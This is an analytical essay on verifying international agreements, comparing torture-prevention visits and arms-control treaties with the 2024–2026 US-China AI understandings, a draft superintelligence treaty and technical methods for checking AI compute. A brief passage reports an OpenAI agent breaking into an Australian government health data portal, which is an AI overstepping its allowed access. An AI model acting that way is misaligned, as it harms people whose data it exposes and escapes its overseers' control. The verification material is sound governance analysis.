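The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the working group on a draft optional protocol* (2002) records the objections to the protocol. The United States disliked giving visitors "virtually unrestricted authority" and did not want states outside the protocol to help pay for it through the UN budget. Cuba and Egypt wanted a right to refuse visits for reasons of national security. Several delegations, including Japan's, argued that a text without consensus would attract too few members to be effective. The Dutch delegation replied that the protocol was optional, so any government with constitutional difficulties could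 stay out. Costa Rica added that many of the opponents had not ratified the convention.

Costa Rica decided not to ask for another session and put the text to a vote. It had to pass through four UN bodies in 2002:

| UN body | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Human Rights, April | 29 | 10 | 14 |
| Economic and Social Council, July | 35 | 8 | 10 |
| General Assembly's Third Committee, November | 104 | 8 | 37 |
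| General Assembly, 18 December | 127 | 4 | 42 |

The protocol came closest to defeat in April, when Cuba moved that the commission take no action and lost by 28 votes to 21. In July the United States tried to reopen the text and lost by 29 to 15. Support for the protocol grew from 55% of the states taking part in the April vote to 73% in December. China, Cuba, Egypt and Japan, which had voted against it earlier, abstained in December. The United States, the Marshall Islands, Nigeria and Palau cast the four votes against it.

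The vote only opened the protocol for states to join and did not require any state to admit visitors, so a majority could reasonably override the rest. The opponents' one real loss was financial, because the UN's regular budget would cover the protocol's costs.

### What the visitors may do

The protocol took effect on 22 June 2006, after 20 states had ratified it. A state that joins agrees in advance to let the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture into any place where the state holds people, including police stations, psychiatric hospitals and unofficial jails. The subcommittee tells a government when it will visit the country but chooses the places itself. Its members can read the records and talk to prisoners without guards present. The government can object to a visit to a particular place only for urgent reasons, such as national defence or serious disorder, and only temporarily. It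 cannot block visits merely by declaring a state of emergency.

The subcommittee sends its report to the government in confidence. If the government refuses to cooperate, the parent committee can publish the report or make a public statement. Each member must also have a national visiting body within a year of joining. That body can visit far more often than experts from abroad, though some negotiators worried that a weak one would help a government hide abuse.

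The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *OPCAT 20th Anniversary Joint Statement* (2026) reports that the protocol had 96 members in June 2026, a little over half of the convention's more than 170. The United States, China, Russia and Egypt, which all criticized the 2002 text, have not joined. Japan's warning about membership was too pessimistic, but the vote did not get the most powerful objectors to join.

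International visits are also rare. The subcommittee planned six missions for 2026 (BSS, *SPT Welcomes Bangladesh's Ratification of OPCAT*, 2025), and at that rate it would visit each member about once in 16 years. The protocol's supporters had insisted on funding from the UN budget so that poor countries could afford to join and the visitors would be independent. The UN is now short of cash, and the subcommittee's chair could not travel to present its annual report in April 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). By July, governments had nominated only six candidates for 13 seats on the subcommittee (GQUAL Campaign, *What's at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections*, 2026).

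### Secrets and rivals

Aviation auditors read regulations, training files and inspection records. A bad audit can embarrass a government and cost its airlines business, but it does not help an enemy choose targets. Governments also gain little by cheating, since their own citizens fly on the aircraft. Prison visits are more likely to expose state secrets, because intelligence services hold people too, which presumably worried Cuba and Egypt. But the visitors want to know how guards treat prisoners, and a country's defence seldom depends on hiding that. In both cases a state can reveal enough to satisfy inspectors without making itself easier to attack, which Coe and Vaynman found was often impossible in arms control.

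Supporters of prison visits could also go ahead without the United States or China, because Costa Rica is no less safe if it opens its prisons and other countries don't. A state may well be less safe, though, if it opens its weapons laboratories and a rival doesn't.

American pressure on airlines worked partly because complying demanded so little. A government had to hire inspectors and enforce rules it had already accepted, and in return its airlines could expand in a very large market. A military rival may give up trade rather than show foreigners its weapons programme. Economic pressure can still secure some access, as relief from sanctions did in Iran, but the access may last only as long as the bargain.

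## The AI agreements reached so far

Governments later added audits to a binding treaty on aviation and visits to one on torture, but most of their AI agreements are not treaties. The United States and China have reached three political understandings, each after a meeting of their presidents. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has written a binding convention that excludes national defence. None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI model anyone may build.

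| Agreement | Who is bound | How a breach would come to light | Provision for adding verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear weapons decisions, November 2024 | The United States and China, politically | Intelligence or a leak | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China, politically | One side discovers an incident that the other did not report | None |
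| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | The United States and China, politically, by the American account | Intelligence or a leak | None announced |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it, legally | National oversight bodies and states' own reports | No duty to add any, but the parties can amend the text |

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes several other AI initiatives that governments worked on in 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for sharing innovation. The United States leads Pax Silica, a nonbinding declaration on supply chains for chips and minerals. The United Nations held the first session of a Global Dialogue open to all 193 members. Any of these could later host negotiations,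 but so far they offer cooperation and discussion, so there is little to verify.

### What Washington and Beijing have announced

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes this from the American account of the meeting. Beijing accepts the commitment too, and a report by Chinese state television, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), describes it and adds that both countries promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear promise probably required little of either side, because the United States had already adopted the policy for itself in 2022 and few leaders want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

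The second understanding came out of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

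*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' announcements match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This difference is trivial, but because the governments issued separate announcements, a more serious one would be just as hard to settle.

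Neither announcement defines an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, had proposed a system for incidents that could threaten national security. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or explain what would follow an alert. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood the channel was already running.

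A government can report only the incidents it knows about. CCTV News reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and that the company noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington might have had nothing to report for two months, and Beijing could not have known whether Washington had delayed the warning deliberately. The companies that would notice such incidents first have no announced role in the channel.

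It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September. EconoTimes reported that the next talks were still due on 17 November, and Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue. Neither the Chinese account of that meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session, so the presidents' conversation may have been the whole November round.

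That meeting produced the third and vaguest understanding. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him describing it as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign, after which machines could choose the targets by themselves.

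Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's advice rather than an agreement between the two men, and it does not mention military decisions. The Chinese account therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

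### Political promises without a treaty

Lonergan considers the September agreement a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to start a conflict by mistake. Lonergan does not count it as arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and has no verification or enforcement. The annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are also confidence-building measures, and in 40 years they have not developed into verification.

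A president can drop a political understanding without notice, and the other government can't claim the remedies that treaty law provides for a breach. There is also no treaty to amend or attach a protocol to. In one way this makes verification easier to add, since only two governments have to agree and no amendment rule applies.

The United States and the Soviet Union also observed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit for years before they ratified the treaty and added inspections. But that limit was numerical, and seismic stations abroad could roughly measure whether tests exceeded it. The Shenzhen understanding has no published text, no numerical limit and no obvious equivalent of seismic monitoring.

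### Why "a human must be involved" is hard to check

An inspector can count missiles before anyone uses them. If a treaty allows 100 and the inspector finds 112, the owner has broken it, and the extra 12 will be difficult to remove unnoticed. Human involvement is harder to inspect because it is part of how people and software reach a decision. The same launcher, radar and control room can operate with or without it, and an officer could switch off the approval step an hour after the inspectors leave.

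The word "involved" is also very loose. If a system proposes 600 targets during a ten-hour shift and one officer has to approve each of them, the officer has a minute per target. If it proposes 3,600, the officer has ten seconds. Inspectors reading the records would find a human approval for every strike in both cases, although in the second the officer could do little more than click.

CCTV News, citing CNN, reported that American forces nearly boarded a merchant ship because of a chatbot's mistake. An American intelligence analyst had used the chatbot, which misidentified the ship's cargo and led the military to believe it was carrying nuclear material. As forces prepared to board, an officer reviewed the intelligence again and discovered that AI had helped produce it. This second review prevented the boarding, but a rule requiring only human involvement would not have required it, since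 people were involved throughout, including when the mistake went unnoticed.

The best evidence of whether a person or a machine made a decision would be in computer logs and command procedures. The inspected country controls the logs and could edit them, and command procedures are among a military's most sensitive secrets. An enemy who knew which people must approve a nuclear launch, and how quickly they could do it, would know better how to prevent one. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors would need a lot of access to deter cheating, and that much access would be dangerous to grant. Satellites can't provide the missing evidence, because a crater looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target.

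The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons may survive without verification because a government gains little by breaking it, though a leader who fears a surprise attack has some reason to automate retaliation. In 1971, American officials similarly reasoned that governments had little to gain from biological weapons, but they misjudged how much the Soviet Union wanted them.

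The temptation is stronger in ordinary combat, where a weapon that waits for a human loses time and may become useless if the enemy jams its radio link. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said in 2026 that the United States would build an "AI-first" fighting force. Tanner and colleagues report that in June Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Each country can therefore keep revising what it counts as sufficient human control and still say it has kept the promise.

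### The Council of Europe's convention

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* was the first binding international treaty on AI. Its parties must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights and democratic institutions, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed that day. China took no part in drafting it.

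The Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind its signatories until it enters into force. That happens about three months after five of them, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after the convention opened for signature, too few had ratified it.

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention. It must also have at least one independent national body with the expertise and powers to oversee compliance. These bodies could be effective inside their own countries, but no foreign inspector may visit a ministry or an AI laboratory to check whether a report is true. This arrangement roughly matches "demonstrated compliance" on Wan and colleagues' scale. It is still firmer than the declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, because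 reporting is a legal duty.

The convention applies most directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each government chooses whether to apply the convention's rules to other private companies, which build most of the leading models, or to take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside the convention, so even if the United States and China both joined, it would do nothing to verify their promises about weapons.

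The treaty does not require its parties to negotiate international verification. Any party may propose an amendment, but the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve it and every party must accept it before it takes effect. A single government could therefore block an amendment adding inspections.

The conference has more freedom over reporting. It decides the format of the reports, can recommend how to apply the convention, and can discuss additions to it. It could, for instance, ask governments to list the AI systems their national bodies have examined and the problems they found. Aviation audits grew in small steps like this, but ICAO's members could make them mandatory by resolution. The AI convention gives its conference no comparable power.

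### A first step or a substitute

Rivals can make promises like these while they still distrust each other. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao argued that the two countries need only accept that they share some vulnerabilities to set up the alert system. Sun said designated contacts and agreed categories of incident would help them establish the facts early in a crisis. A public norm can also help inside a government, because an official who objects to removing people from a weapon's controls can cite the president's commitment.

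A channel is useful only if someone answers, and in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system would be easy to achieve but would do little to reduce competition.

Leaders who start with a weak promise may have no political will left for a stronger one. Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe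 but won't take aggressive action together because they value AI too highly as a way to compete. A leader under public pressure to control AI could point to the dialogue and do nothing more.

Cold War history partly supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and concluded the partial test ban within weeks, so the small agreement did not prevent the larger one. But the partial ban ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and the full ban came only decades later.

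Both governments still have something to trade after their AI promises because neither Washington nor Beijing has given up any AI capability, unlike the United States when Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and could offer to relax them in a later deal.

Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If American and Chinese testers could agree on how to measure what a model can do, a later treaty could use their methods for verification. Seismologists from rival countries did comparable work before the full nuclear test ban. The two governments have announced no joint tests so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

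## A draft AI treaty with verification built in, and what could be checked

The promises that Washington and Beijing have made about AI give neither side a right to inspect anything. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that relies on inspection throughout. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles and compares most of them with earlier arms control treaties. The researchers accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the draft, but it is a useful test case because it contains specific limits, deadlines and voting rules.

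The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training rather than the model's abilities.

### Limits on training

| Operations used in a training run | Rule in the draft |
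|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

The ban would have affected models already on the market. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by then. Developers had publicly released many of these, so a treaty could not recall them and could only limit their further training.

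Suppose a university wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² operations. It must first show the treaty's technical staff all its code and training data, and its estimate of the operations needed. An American and a Chinese inspector then come to the data centre to check that the code uses only approved techniques. Either inspector can refuse permission, and neither may take any data away. The technical staff can ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if it shows worrying abilities.

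The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because such research would weaken any limit based on computation. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large research effort but might miss a small one.

### Counting the chips

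Inspectors can count chips more easily than the operations they perform. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their location and contents, and would then update the register every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move the chips and could destroy them only under supervision.

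Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. This looks feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

The 16-chip limit is based on how long training would take on that many chips. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the largest cluster exempt from monitoring could train a small model but could not practically carry out a banned run.

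Under the MIRI draft, the technical staff would choose the verification methods for declared sites and update them as technology improved. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This would give the owner a strong reason to want a method that works, whereas in the biological weapons talks, the failure to agree on a method left every laboratory unchecked.

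### Two governments with vetoes

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, but either government could veto its decisions. The director-general could tighten the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Amendments would take effect for every member as soon as the council agreed. This would avoid a long round of ratifications, but other countries would have to give two rival governments a great deal of power over them.

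Any member could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

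The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the information the technical body collects and letting each run its own verification. Inspectors would also work at declared sites without a vote each time. However, a country might still veto a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, where it would be most useful.

### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues argue against signing a lighter agreement now and imposing strict limits only if AI becomes dangerous, because nobody knows when that will happen. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor how people use it as well as what they train, which is harder and more intrusive. More countries would also have chips by then.

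Another objection is that a system for monitoring computers and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The reply is that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people, and that narrow legal authority and international oversight could limit abuse. The reply may justify the risk for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would work in a country without independent courts.

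The draft's enforcement rules are also alarming. As a last resort, they allow members to sabotage or bomb facilities in any country trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that states might do this anyway, and that an explicit rule would deter violations and limit the response. But the rule could also give a government a legal excuse to attack a rival on weak evidence, and the council would review the attack only afterwards.

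MIRI's researchers outline a way to build the missing political will in stages. The United States and China would begin with declarations and joint research on verification, then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs. They would test checks on chip use and negotiate limits only after those steps. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. Even a treaty with built-in verification might therefore have to follow agreements that include very little verification.

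### What inspectors could check today

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published in July 2025, assessed how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement. It concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. It rated verification for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years. Scher worked on both this report and the MIRI draft, so the two are not fully independent.

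The methods differ widely in maturity:

| Method | What it could establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips and data centres | Where a country keeps its computing power | Probably usable now for sites with 10,000 or more H100s, uncertain around 1,000, difficult below 100 |
| Records of chip use | What work the chips did | Some leading chips have useful features, but adding new ones would take years |
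| Re-running samples | Whether the records are accurate | Pilot |
| Network monitoring | Whether chips are training a model or only running one | The components are mature, but their use for verification is at the pilot stage |
| Inspection with managed access | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Established in other treaties, but not yet agreed for AI |

The verification methods work best in combination. Suppose a country declares that a data centre with 10,000 chips only runs an existing model for customers. Inspectors first compare the chips and cables with the declaration, while the host covers unrelated equipment. They then check how fast the connections between the chips are. With the AI methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so slow connections would in effect rule out training.

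Next, trusted equipment makes a cryptographic commitment to each piece of work. The commitment is a short string of characters computed from the data. It does not reveal the data, but if the owner later produces a different version, the string will not match.

Finally, inspectors pick some of the records at random. The owner supplies the original data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and secured. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprints, run the work again and compare the results. Only the result of this check leaves the centre. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Re-running can test only the work that the equipment recorded, so inspectors still have to visit the site to check that the equipment covers all the chips.

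The fingerprints could come from the AI chips or from separate devices on the network. Some leading chips already support "confidential computing", which lets two parties check a computation without seeing each other's data. Designing new features into chips would take several years, and a rival government could not easily confirm that a finished chip had no hidden functions. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install separate devices within months, but do not settle how expensive or difficult this would be on a large scale.

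Chinese researchers are working on these questions too. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's data or weights, the numbers that training produces. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The two views are compatible, because a proof can be mathematically sound before anyone has built equipment that both governments trust to supply its data.

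### "Pacing the Frontier" and the first pilots

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

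The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

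Amodo and Lucid Computing describe their pilots in a joint article, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs some of the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat that equipment, has the final say over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

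Lucid's arrangement should provide better evidence than the trial visits to vaccine plants in the 1990s, where no host was trying to conceal anything. But both pilots are small, and a treaty's verification system would have to cover data centres with tens of thousands of chips. The companies cite the 1988 Soviet-American Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration, but neither mentions Chinese participation in its own pilot.

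### Better monitoring can mean better spying

Governments might refuse to install the equipment even if pilot tests show that it works. Daley argues that a better monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach, because the software that detects a violation can also extract secrets from the same data.

Daley's example agreement is milder than MIRI's. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but could keep building more powerful models. The body would receive regular figures on chip use, which over time could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. An analyst who combined them with electricity use, satellite images and hiring records might work out when the next model was due. A rival could also store the figures and analyse them years later with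 better AI, so a government has to consider what future software might reveal.

In Coe and Vaynman's framework, better analysis reduces both the access inspectors need and the access the inspected state can accept. Inspectors can learn more from less access, but any access they get also reveals more. If the amount the state can accept falls faster than the amount inspectors need, there is less room for agreement.

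Daley's remedy is "filterability": separating the finding on compliance from all other information, and letting the inspected country audit what inspectors collect, keep and disclose. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind, but only in six narrow tasks. The warning applies most clearly to systems that collect data continuously. A neutral data centre that released only a verdict on compliance should reveal much less, if both governments trusted its security.

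As in the test ban talks, governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, including how large a training run the system must detect. Daley adds that if the system detects a violation only after training has finished, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

### What delay could cost

While governments wait for better methods, training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the requirement after n years would be 10²⁶ ÷ 6ⁿ or 10²⁶ ÷ 3ⁿ:

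| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold gain a year | Operations needed, threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

At the sixfold rate, the computation needed to train the same model would fall below the threshold for MIRI's ban after about two and a half years. After five years, it would be barely more than the 10²² operations that the draft allows without approval, and 16 H100s could train the model in about nine days. The committee that wrote the nuclear safeguards rules took about a year, during which the computation needed would fall sixfold at this rate. The attempt to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention took ten years before it failed, and over that time the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 60 million.

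This is an illustration, not a forecast. The ten-year figure implies that a single H100 could train the model in under half an hour, which is hard to believe. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, and may even make small ones worse, so gains measured on large models may not continue as the runs shrink. The rate could also rise if AI takes over more of the research, or fall if a treaty restricts it.

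Even a much slower improvement would make verification harder. Treaty members can vote to lower a limit on operations, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters. At the chip speed assumed in MIRI's calculation, a month-long run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 39,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ needs about 3,900, and a run of 10²⁴ about 390. In MIRI's assessment, detection is already uncertain at around 1,000 chips.

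Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a high threshold would already miss many leading models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published previously secret data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan also said most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

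backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. It is certainly bad news for a threshold of 10²⁶, which would have exempted most of the year's Claude models. It is less damaging to MIRI's limit, which is a hundred times lower, though Kaplan's statement does not show how many of the models exceeded that. As a reply to the post points out, "most" also leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

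A treaty could instead limit something closer to ability. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More efficient training would not make such a limit obsolete in the same way, because loss measures the result of training rather than the computation used. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks, and noted that loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A limit on loss would also be harder for a rival state to check. Inspectors can count chips without access to a model, but to measure loss they would have to test the model itself, which is among companies' most closely guarded secrets.

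## Why some treaties gained verification and others did not

The Biological Weapons Convention is unusual in still having no verification half a century after states signed it. The negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the aviation convention and the torture convention also left inspections or audits for later, but all four treaties gained some after four to 55 years. The second column of the table counts the years from signing until inspectors or auditors could start work.

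| Treaty | Years until verification | Duty to negotiate it | Decision rule | Existing body | Telling banned from permitted activity | Shock or lever | Who stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | None after 54 | No | Consensus | None | Hard | Exposure of the Soviet programme, not enough | Not applicable |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | 4 (built in) | Yes, in the biological convention | Consensus to write it, two-thirds votes since | None, created by the treaty | Hard | Iraqi gas attacks, Soviet change of policy | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |
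| Threshold test ban, 1974 | 16 | No | Both governments | None | Easy to detect a test, hard to measure it | Gorbachev, withheld ratification | Nobody (two parties) |
| Full test ban, 1996 | Built in, not in force after 30 | Promise in the 1963 preamble | Consensus failed, UN vote succeeded | Group of Scientific Experts | Easy except for the smallest tests | End of the Cold War | Nine states whose ratification it needs |
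| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: first safeguards | 4 | Yes, with a deadline | IAEA board, then each state | IAEA | Hard | Industrial states withheld ratification | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: wider inspections | 29 | No | IAEA board, then each state | IAEA | Hard | Iraq's secret programme | Brazil, Egypt, Iran and others |
| Aviation, 1944 | 55 | No | Assembly resolution | ICAO | Easy | American limits on flights, poor early results | No member |
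| Torture, 1984 | 22 | No | Majority vote, then optional | UN human rights bodies | Fairly easy inside a prison | Supporters forced a vote | Almost half the members, including the United States, China and Russia |

A duty to negotiate verification may speed its adoption. The first nuclear safeguards agreements took effect four years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The first inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention took just as long to begin, even though negotiators had settled the main rules before anyone signed. But members of the other three treaties added verification without having promised to negotiate it.

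Most of the successful efforts could also use an organisation that already existed. *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos, 2016) found that governments often prefer this. In its random sample of international agreements, 63% of the human rights agreements gave monitoring to an existing organisation, compared with 10% of the economic ones. Using an existing organisation avoids a fight over creating one. However, governments may build strong organisations mainly in areas where they are already willing to accept checks, in which case the organisations contributed less to these successes than it seems.

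Timing may also explain the difference, since governments agreed on five of the seven verification systems in the table between 1990 and 1998. Wan and colleagues think that strong verification requires rivals to trust each other while also feeling highly vulnerable to each other, and that this combination disappeared after the 1990s. But good timing was not enough, because the biological weapons talks ran through the same decade and still failed.

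### How postponing can lock itself in

Signing a treaty without verification can remove a state's reason to accept verification later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values a ban on some weapon at 10. Verification adds 3, because the state would be surer that others were complying, but admitting inspectors subtracts 5 by exposing secrets and causing disruption. If the ban comes with inspections, the state gains 10 + 3 − 5 = 8, so it signs. If the ban comes first, the state already has the 10 when talks on inspections begin. Adding inspections would then change its total by 3 − 5 = −2, so it refuses, even though its preferences have not changed.

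A second state values the ban at 4 and verification at 1, but it would lose 7 from inspections. So it would sign only a ban without inspections.

| Choice | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a ban without inspections | 10 | 4 |
| Sign a ban with inspections | 8 | −2 |
| Add inspections to a ban already in force | −2 | −6 |

The first state would have accepted inspections if negotiators had insisted on them, so its case counts against deferring verification. The second supports deferral because it would have refused to sign a treaty that required inspections.

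More generally, let b be the value of the ban to a state, v the value of verification and c the cost of inspections. The state will accept a ban with inspections if c is no more than b + v, but it will accept inspections on their own only if c is no more than v. If c is no more than v, postponing inspections does no harm, because the state will accept them at any time. If c is more than b + v, the state will sign only a ban without inspections. Postponing does harm when c is between v and b + v, which for the first state are 3 and 13. The difference between these limits is b, so the more a state wants a ban, the more leverage negotiators give away by letting it have the ban without inspections.

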